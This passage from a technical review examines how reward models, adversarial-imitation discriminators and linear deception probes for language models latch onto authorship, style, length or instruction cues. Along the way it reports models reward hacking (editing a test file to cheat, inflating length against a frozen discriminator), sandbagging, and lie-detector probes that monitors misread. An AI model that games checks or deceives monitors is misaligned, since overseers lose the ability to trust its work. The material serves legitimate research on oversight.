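The training data also mattered. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on another collection did. Tulu's data included responses by an earlier version of Tulu, and developers had used the same data to train a later version, so the data reflected both Tulu's style and its preferences. GPT-4o labelled the 270,000 pairs in this data. When an AI judge labels the data, the reward model also learns to predict any favouritism the judge has.

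Since all the reward models ranked the same responses, this result can't come from differences in quality between the eight writers, but it could come from differences in skill between the reward models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen were particularly good at maths, where Qwen is also strong. Such a reward model might rank a sound piece of Qwen's reasoning higher than other reward models do because it can follow the reasoning and they can't.

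Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* how a base model's biases can survive training. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to such words.

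Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With about 77,000 training pairs, it narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Closing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more, and even that wasn't enough when one of the models was Qwen.

These experiments measure reward models' preferences for certain values in one-word answers, not for particular authors. But if a reward model keeps some of its base model's preference for certain words, it will tend to score the base model's text higher, even if no preference pair trained it to do so.

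### Measuring closeness to one model's style

Fein and colleagues looked for sensitivity to particular models' styles in five reward models, including some of the best available. They used the panel-based measure of style described earlier. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they added up the log-probabilities that a language model $m$ gives to the response's tokens and divided by the length in bytes:

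$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)}\sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the figures comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity over the other models in a panel of ten:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

If a response has an average log-probability of −0.50 per byte under model $m$ and the median for the other models is −0.55, then $\Delta s_m$ is 0.05. This means the text is closer than usual to $m$'s style, though $m$ may not have written it.

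The panel consisted of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The texts were 4,800 responses to 2,400 real user prompts, taken from a dataset of responses by 24 language models. For each reward model and each panel model, Fein and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward. This correlation compares how the two measures rank the texts. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

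| Reward model | Average size, ignoring sign | Most positive | Most negative | With its own base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.11 |
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.19 |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.06 |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | −0.05 |
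| OpenAssistant, on DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) | not on the panel |

The correlations between reward rank and closeness to a given model's style averaged about 0.1, and every reward model had at least one between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so closeness in style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks at the average correlation, and for 4% to 16% at the strongest ones.

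The reward models don't seem to favour related models. All five have their most positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, which is not the base of any of them. The one built on Qwen3 0.6B has a slightly negative correlation with its own base model.

Quality could explain some of this. The panel includes older and much smaller models, and text that is more predictable to a fairly capable model than to them may be better text. The negative correlations with Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B fit that explanation. The OpenAssistant reward model fits it less well. It picks the best response on *RewardBench 2* 26% of the time, and guessing would give about 25%, so it can hardly be responding to quality. Yet its correlations with style are about as large as those of the good reward models, and it gives higher scores to text close to Llama 2's style, while most of the others give such text lower scores.

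Topic could also explain the correlation, because Fein and colleagues pooled the responses to all prompts. If responses to one kind of request tend to get high rewards and are also especially predictable to Qwen2.5-7B, a correlation will appear even if style doesn't affect which of two answers to the same question gets the higher reward. Pooling made a large difference in one of their tests of length, where the correlation with reward averaged 0.32 in size across all prompts together but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Reward models are nearly always used to compare responses to the same prompt, so the practical effect of style may also be smaller than the table suggests.

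### Why 1% can matter under optimisation

Correlations of this size have little effect on a single comparison. If both rankings come from roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.1 means that the text closer to the favoured style gets the higher reward in about 53% of random pairs. This rises to about 63% for the largest correlation in the table, 0.37.

Picking the highest-scoring draft makes the effect larger. The best of sixteen drafts scores, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and closeness to the favoured style is 0.1 among the drafts too, the best draft will be, on average, about 0.2 standard deviations closer to that style than the average draft. If the correlation is 0.37, it will be about 0.65 standard deviations closer. But drafts by one model resemble each other, so a standard deviation among them is a small difference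 in style.

Training can increase style's effect on reward because it changes which texts the model writes. The 1% measures how much style contributes to differences among existing texts, not how far a model could shift its style to raise its reward. Suppose the reward is $q + 0.1s$, where $q$ is quality and $s$ is closeness to the favoured style. Both are independent and measured in standard deviations among existing texts. Style then explains 1% of the variation in reward. If training raises $q$ by one unit and $s$ by five, the reward rises by 1.5, and a third of that gain comes from style.

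A result that Christian and colleagues use helps to explain where such training would lead. Developers commonly reward a model for high scores while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. Under that arrangement, the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 is, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt,

$$\log \frac{P_2(y \mid x)}{P_1(y \mid x)}.$$

Fein and colleagues' $\Delta s_m$ has nearly the same form, but it uses the median of the panel in place of model 1 and divides by length. A reward that contains some of $\Delta s_m$ will therefore move a typical model part of the way towards writing like $m$, whether or not $m$ writes well.

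Fein and colleagues warn that a model could also receive inflated rewards simply because the reward model favors its base model's style. They measured correlations and did not train a model against these rewards, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Taking the reward model from another lineage is an obvious precaution, but Malik and colleagues got worse results from reinforcement learning when they did so.

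## What happens when a judge is trained to tell expert text from model text?

Some training methods use authorship as the label, whereas in ordinary preference data authorship predicts the label only by accident. A developer may have good examples of a task, such as worked solutions or human stories, but no way to score new attempts. The developer can then train a classifier to tell the examples from a model's attempts, and use the classifier's output as the model's reward. Researchers call this adversarial imitation. The classifier is the discriminator, the source of the examples is the expert, and the model is the learner. The discriminator and the learner train in turns, and the learner receives more reward the more its output resembles the expert's. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), dates from 2016, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*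 (2025) describes the many variants that followed.

### What an ideal discriminator rewards

Let $p_{\text{expert}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{learner}}(y)$ be the probabilities that the expert and the learner produce a text $y$. If the discriminator sees equally many texts from each, its standard training objective for that text is to maximise $p_{\text{expert}}\log D + p_{\text{learner}}\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability it gives to the expert. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, show, setting the derivative to zero gives

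$$D(y) = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(y)}{p_{\text{expert}}(y) + p_{\text{learner}}(y)}.$$

One common reward is the log-odds of this probability, which simplifies to a log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(y)}{p_{\text{learner}}(y)}.$$

Quality doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the reward only as far as it distinguishes the expert from the learner.

Suppose the expert solves 95% of problems and the learner 50%. A success then scores ln(0.95/0.50) = 0.64 and a failure scores ln(0.05/0.50) = −2.30, a gap of 2.94. Once the learner solves 94%, a success scores 0.01 and a failure −0.18, so the gap shrinks to 0.19. Now suppose a stock opening phrase appears in 60% of the expert's texts and 10% of the learner's, whether or not the solution is right. Using the phrase adds 1.79 to the score and omitting it subtracts 0.81. This gap of 2.60 remains as long as the learner's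 style stays the same.

| Learner's text | Reward when the learner solves 50% | Reward when the learner solves 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with the tell | 2.43 | 1.80 |
| Right, without the tell | −0.17 | −0.80 |
| Wrong, with the tell | −0.51 | 1.61 |
| Wrong, without the tell | −3.11 | −0.99 |

At first, a correct solution without the stylistic tell that marks expert text outscores a wrong solution with it. Later, the wrong solution scores 2.41 higher. This happens even with a perfect discriminator, because correctness by then barely distinguishes the learner from the expert, while style still does. The problem is partly self-correcting. If the learner's accuracy fell to 80%, the score gap between correct and wrong solutions would widen again to 1.56, but that is still less than the tell adds to the score.

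### Tells the learner can and cannot copy

If the learner can copy the tell, it can go from using it in 10% of its texts to using it in 60%, and the gap of 2.60 disappears. That may do no harm if the developer keeps retraining the discriminator. A frozen discriminator keeps scoring texts with the tell 2.60 higher, however common the tell becomes, so the learner will tend to put it in every text.

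A tell that the learner cannot copy causes a different problem. Suppose a robot arm has a dark gripper in 99.9% of the expert's recordings and never in the learner's. This multiplies the ratio $p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{learner}}$ by 0.001 for everything the learner does, so the log-ratio reward always falls by 6.9 and the gap between success and failure stays the same. But some methods use the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which equals $\log(1 + p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{learner}})$. If the learner succeeds half the time, the gripper shrinks the gap under this reward from 0.97 to 0.002. In practice, the discriminator also gets little training signal about success, because its loss is close to zero once the gripper's colour separates the two groups.

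A language model generates every word the discriminator reads, so it can in principle copy most of the stylistic features that distinguish expert text, whereas a robot cannot control its lighting or where objects lie at the start.

### Two irrelevant blocks

The diagnosis comes from robotics. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images. For each task, they used 100 demonstrations by people steering the arm. Each attempt lasted 200 steps and scored one point for every step in which the task was solved, but the learner never saw these points.

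A strengthened version of GAIL scored about 165 on the task of lifting a red block. Adding a blue and a green block that had nothing to do with the task reduced its score to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. Two checks support this explanation. The learner did much better when its training attempts began from the same block positions as the demonstrations, and the discriminator classified 25 new human demonstrations as the learner's.

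They also simulated a judge that always tells expert from learner by giving every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame a reward of 0. Learners trained this way scored about half as high as the researchers' own method on the plain lifting task and made no progress when extra blocks were added. They probably learned something on the plain task only because their training data included the demonstrations, which had rewards of 1.

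The researchers' method, TRAIL, penalises the discriminator if it can tell the first ten frames of expert attempts from the first ten of the learner's. Hardly any of the task has happened by then, so any difference between those frames must be irrelevant to it. TRAIL also cuts the learner's attempts short when they seem to be succeeding. This keeps success rarer in the learner's data than in the expert's, so the reward for success stays high. The strengthened GAIL also cut attempts short, so the penalty accounts for the difference between the two methods.

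TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks, and it still worked when the expert's gripper had a different colour. But it also needed random changes to the images' brightness and framing, and without them it scored about 10 with the extra blocks.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried a more general penalty, meant to discourage reliance on cues whose link to the expert label changes between parts of the data. In one set of runs, a simulated four-legged robot's average score rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. Another simulated robot's score rose from 942 to 2,353, still far below the expert's 9,019.

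The opening words of an answer could serve the same purpose as TRAIL's early frames, since they often reveal who wrote the answer but rarely show whether it is right. However, they would cover only the signs of authorship that appear that early. The language-model methods of 2025 and 2026 use other approaches.

### When imitation is the aim

Sometimes the developer wants the learner to write like the expert. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its text. Their discriminator learned from pairs in which GPT-5-Chat's response always counted as the better one. This method can reward style, which isn't a problem when the aim is imitation.

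With the new method, GPT-4o's average score for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses raised the score only to 50.6, even though the fine-tuned model shared more short word sequences with the teacher. The discriminator therefore seems to have rewarded more than copied phrases. Human raters also preferred the new method's responses in most comparisons.

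These scores don't show that the student became as capable as its teacher, because GPT-4o may have favoured the student's longer responses or the style of a related model. The student's responses grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329.

Retraining the discriminator mattered, as the formula predicts. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began producing overlong responses after about 300 training steps, some of them 1,300 tokens long. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), shows that the reward depends on which of the student's texts the discriminator trains on, and adds lasting comparisons to make the reward more stable.

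### Putting both authors on both sides

Style doesn't matter in reasoning problems. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn a reward for sound reasoning from expert solutions alone. They expected that labelling all expert text good and all learner text bad would teach the discriminator style, so they changed the labels to put expert and learner text in both classes. A learner's solution counts as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and expert solutions with inserted errors, such as a changed number or a flipped sign, count as bad.

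They tested these changes on school maths problems with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| How the discriminator's examples were labelled | Learner's accuracy | AUROC for right against wrong solutions | Gain from picking the highest-scoring draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| By author | 31% | 0.62 | 4 points |
| By agreement with the expert's answer | 56% | 0.77 | 8 points |
| By agreement, plus corrupted expert solutions | 56% | 0.85 | 18 points |

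The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 in the first row to 0.54 in the last, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

The jump from 31% to 56% has two possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Labelling by agreement removes the author shortcut, but it also trains the discriminator on which answers are right, much as an answer key would. In the main experiments, training directly on an answer key gave higher accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions.

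The learned reward beat ordinary fine-tuning on expert solutions in seven of the nine comparisons, counting the best of its three versions each time. On school maths, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% with the learned reward and 70.1% with fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the learned reward on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, scoring 43.3% rather than 47.2%.

The learned reward can also score individual steps, which an answer key can't do. Fanconi and colleagues put a single error into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. The fall came within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, against about 12% by chance. Authorship can't explain this, because the rest of the solution was unchanged. But the errors were of the same kinds used in training, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

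*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) still uses the author as the label, but its discriminator compares two answers. The discriminator, a reasoning model, is given an expert answer and a learner answer to the same question and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. As the learner catches up, a classifier given one answer at a time ends up guessing, which makes the reward mostly noise. In a test on maths problems, removing the side-by-side comparison lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 36.9%, and removing only the option of a tie lowered it to 38.6%.

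The discriminator sees the answers but not the learner's reasoning, which limits how much it can rely on style. Style should matter least in Countdown, a puzzle whose answer is just a short formula combining four numbers to make 24. A small model trained with the discriminator reached 54.4% there, compared with 40.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.7% when a program checked its answers. On the maths problems, the gap was wider: a model of the same size reached 41.3% with the discriminator and 50.9% with a checker. Those problems are also much harder to check, so style isn't necessarily the reason for the wider gap.

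The same method was also used to train the learner to write poems, where style is much of the aim. GPT-5 preferred the learner's poem to the human expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Limiting what the discriminator can see

A discriminator cannot reward signs of authorship that are not in its input. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gave its discriminator only eight numbers per response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, five measures of topic, and length. GPT-5.1 wrote the expert responses, in one version for adults and one for children. The goal was to match the audience, so some imitation of the expert responses' style was welcome.

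After ordinary fine-tuning on these responses, a small Qwen model beat its original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training with the discriminator raised this to 85.8%. Training to maximise the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered it to 73.8%, so this model benefited from learning how the expert balanced the features. With a Gemma model, maximising the two scores worked better, giving a win rate of 75.9% compared with 61.8% for the discriminator. A single AI judge decided all these comparisons, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect its bias towards a certain style or length.

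Even with only eight features, the discriminator could be exploited through response length. When it was frozen, the Qwen model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was only 58.1%. The discriminator's AUROC fell to 0.076, meaning it nearly always rated the Qwen model's responses as more "expert" than the expert's own. Retraining the discriminator during training kept responses at around 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even when the discriminator was frozen. The fault was easy to find in such a short list of features because the discriminator's weights on length were large and positive. A short list doesn't rule out subtler faults, though, because the model that scores helpfulness may itself respond to style.

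### Requiring a correct answer first

If a program can check the answer, the discriminator can judge only how the learner reached it. Damani and colleagues multiply the rewards from the check and the discriminator. An output that passes the check earns $D$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the expert. One that fails earns zero, whatever its style. They also train the discriminator only on learner outputs that pass, which keeps obvious failures out of its training data.

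One task was to fix bugs in short programs, where people usually change very little. Training with both the discriminator and the check raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training with the check alone. But the model trained with the check alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite being prompted not to, while the model trained with both made edits about as small as people's. For this task, the researchers wanted human style as well as correct fixes. Training with the discriminator alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy, so the discriminator had not learned to recognise a correct fix.

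For stories, the check was whether an AI judge preferred the model's story to a human one. A discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length and made training unstable, so the researchers gave it summaries of plot, style and tone instead. The model's win rate against human stories, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%. A model trained with the AI judge alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.

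In the third task, a version of Countdown, the learner could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Models trained on the test alone cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding the discriminator cut this to about 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Judging authorship was useful here because cheating had become a sign that an output came from the learner. But about 10% of the expert demonstrations cheated too. If the learner cheats half the time, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating output a reward of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one 0.64. If the learner cheats only 1% of the time, a cheating output gets 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, which favours cheating. The formula explains why cheating fell, but not why it stayed well below 10%. Perhaps the learner's way of cheating didn't look like the expert's.

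## What do probes for deception pick up from their training data?

Like a discriminator, a probe for deception learns from labelled examples, though its input is a model's activations rather than finished text. Honest and deceptive examples rarely differ in honesty alone. They may come from different authors or different instructions. One group may be text that the model would never have written, or free dialogue where the other is multiple choice. A probe can use any of these differences to separate the two groups.

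### How a linear probe learns

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs a model over labelled texts and records its activations at one layer, which gives a vector $h$ for each token. The probe consists of a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it estimates

$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. To score a whole response, many probes average over its tokens. The researcher then picks a threshold, for example the score that only 1% of ordinary chat responses exceed. Anything that shifts the activations in the direction of $w$ raises the score, whether or not it has to do with lying.

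Natarajan and colleagues describe a widely used recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The researcher inserts a plain fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe trains on all but the last five tokens, so the sentence breaks off before it becomes true or false. The words are the same in both replies, so the probe learns to tell which instruction came before them.

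The original paper reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for this probe on Llama 3.3 70B's own responses in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading. It also reports that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that 1% of unrelated chat responses exceeded. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After the correction, the catch rate was 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

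### A dataset with two authors

Suppose a researcher wants a lie detector for a model that rarely lies unprompted. The researcher uses the model's own correct answers to 500 questions as honest examples and pays people to write 500 false answers as deceptive ones. The two groups differ in truth, but also in vocabulary, layout and how predictable the text is to the model.

Suppose further that one feature of the activations separates the two authors by four standard deviations, and another separates true from false answers by one. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe gives authorship four times the weight of truth. With a threshold halfway between the two training groups, it flags these shares of answers as lies:

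| | Written by the model | Written by the hired writers |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 2% | 97% |
| False answers | 3% | 98% |

The probe has an AUROC of 0.998 on the training data, which contain only the model's true answers and the writers' false ones. A monitor would have to separate the model's own true answers from its own false ones, and on that task the probe's AUROC is 0.57. A probe that used only the truth feature would have reached 0.76. The author cue raises the probe's score on the researcher's data but leaves it only slightly better than chance at the monitor's task.

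Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a failure much like this one in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. They trained probes to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging when the evaluation mixed texts by different models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. They also did well at separating one model's honest texts from another's, where there was no deception to find. A method that checks a model's consistency across contexts caught 67% of the sandbagging, with false alarms on 5% of honest texts, so the texts did contain some usable evidence of it.

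This is the most direct evidence that a lie detector can learn authorship. But these probes used text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text, rather than the activations of the model under suspicion. There is strong evidence that activation probes use artefacts of their training data, but the direct evidence that the artefact is authorship is weaker. The instruction recipe can't have this fault in its simple form, because the same words appear on both sides. Its tests also used the model's own responses. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a blog post about the work, points out that some earlier "coup probes" used human-written text instead.

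Taking all the examples from the model itself is not enough either. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested the hypothesis that detectors fail because they train on lies the model didn't write. They got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, for example by flattering a user's mistaken opinion or denying an ability. Instead of training probes, they then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than simply asking the model.

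Training on a wider mix of lies did not help. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike, such as two in which the model claimed to be unable to do something. Labeling errors may explain some of the failure, since about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases. Still, the model had written both the lies and the honest answers, so a difference in authors can't explain the failure.

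### Two labels that never disagree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to show why a probe's training data may not determine what it measures. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it did so, then fitted a probe to read the true bit from its activations in conversations with allies.

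In those conversations, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the labels fit a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer equally well. With rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for truth has an AUROC of $1-a$ for the prescribed answer.

On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for truth averaged 0.006 over three training runs, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. The information was still there, since a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read off a stored copy of the bit, which the prompt stated. Someone who mistook the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

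A probe can do well on new data of the kind it was trained on and still fail on other data. Jayabahu fitted two probes to Llama 3.1 8B on conversations with allies, each under a different system prompt. Both were right every time on new conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Instructions as a cue

In the instruction recipe, the label always matches the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and no other single factor explained more than 3%. They conclude that these probes capture an intention to deceive, not the content of the statements. One would expect the same result if each probe had learned something specific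 to the wording of its instructions.

Comparing instructed lies with spontaneous ones helps to separate these readings. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares lies that followed an injected instruction with lies that arose without one. Its detectors separated the instructed lies from truthful responses with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but reached only 0.53 to 0.72 on the spontaneous ones. The drop is large, although spontaneous lies are harder to label and some may be mistakes.

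Apollo Research, which developed the instruction-based detector, found that the probe's scores were much lower on ordinary chat unrelated to deception. Apollo therefore raised the related concern that the probe may partly detect "deception-related" text rather than text that actually deceives.

### Characters who believe false things

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a larger stress test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). They had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answer simple factual questions twice, once as the usual assistant and once in character. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The dataset has 8,916 responses. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if the character would believe it.

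They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. A probe can do well on this test just by recognising the prompt, since all the false answers follow a character prompt and all the true ones an assistant prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt. Three further tests set truth against a single cue:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the wrong answer more probable.
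- **Persona belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, without telling it to voice the belief.
- **Compliance.** Only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "[11]" or "(13)".

The table gives the Llama 3.3 70B AUROCs for eight earlier probes, the team's chat version of one of them, and the team's new probe. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

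| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo Research) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
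| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions (an earlier version) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
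| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The training data largely explain which probes scored almost as well when both answers followed the same prompt. The three earlier probes in the top rows were trained on true and false text with no difference in instructions, and their scores fell by at most 0.02. The next four were trained on data in which the instruction or scenario differed between honest and deceptive examples, and their scores fell by between 0.10 and 0.57.

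All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance, and that one ranks answers backwards on other tests. Developers train assistants to be truthful and to follow instructions, so the two usually occur together, and a probe trained on ordinary examples can easily measure one instead of the other.

These tests also offer indirect evidence about authorship, though neither compares texts by different models. When both answers come after the character prompt, the model wrote the false one in that context, and the true one comes from elsewhere. A probe that treated unfamiliar text as deceptive would rank such pairs backwards, and some of these probes did. But the true answer also disobeys the prompt, which could produce the same ranking. In the likelihood test, where predictability is the intended cue, the Apollo Research probe fell to 0.40 while several others were at or near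 1.00. Familiarity seems to mislead some probes but not others.

The new probe trained on simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and on questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the team designed the training data to remove those correlations. Its results on the characters are better evidence, because the training data contained none, and its AUROC was still at least 0.90 on all three models. The researchers also inserted all the training statements in place of the model's own replies, so off-policy text apparently does little harm when both the true and the false statements are off-policy.

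Probes probably pick up other cues as well. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three single-cue tests, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt, which none of the three cues seems to explain.

### Honest text that sounds deceptive

In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like AI failures, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Apollo Research's probes for false alarms. They collected responses that contain falsehoods or resemble deception but don't try to fool the user. In one test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a student's excuse: "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

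Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in the tests of sarcasm, counterfactuals, the rehearsed lines, and a game of giving only wrong answers. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model paraphrased a lie, translated one into Spanish, or played an alien visiting Earth. When the model played a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of its statements, but the probe trained on instructions flagged only 4%.

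The rehearsed, paraphrased and translated lies all came from the same earlier dataset, so a false statement in the text isn't enough to trigger these probes. Speaking the line in character may matter more. The paraphrases and translations also came with ordinary assistant remarks, which would lower an average over the whole response. The alien's low rate may mean little, because its statements aren't always false. In the example Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

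The two stress tests also differ on what a good probe should do. Gupta and colleagues label the medieval peasant honest, since a character with limited knowledge isn't trying to mislead anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues label the medieval physician's false answers as lies, because they could still harm a user. A probe trained on role-play flags false statements by such characters, which counts as a false alarm in the first study and a success in the second. Whether role-play is an artefact depends on whether the probe's builder chooses to detect falsehood or an intention to deceive.

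### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that "deception" covers behaviours too different for one probe to detect, so an organisation should decide which kind it is worried about and train a probe for that. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and for seven controls, then tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

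The probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, selected on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain was on a set of lies that models told under pressure, where the standard probe scored 0.374 and one trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Where the model had simply been told to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984, leaving almost no room to improve.

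0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers chose each winner by its results on the test data, and the highest of some twenty scores will beat the average partly by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain is available when the overseer knows the kind of deception beforehand, which is often not the case. A wider choice of instructions doesn't always help. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training sets on their own collection of prompted lies, the median accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

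Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe on part of each test dataset and scored it on the rest. Its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Because a probe can do this well on nearly any of these datasets after training on it, a near-perfect score is little evidence that the probe can recognise deception elsewhere.

### Models that researchers trained to deceive

Researchers have few natural examples of a model that lies to protect a goal of its own, so they often fine-tune a model to behave that way. They call the result a model organism. This lets them know what the model is hiding, but the fine-tuning itself changes the activations.

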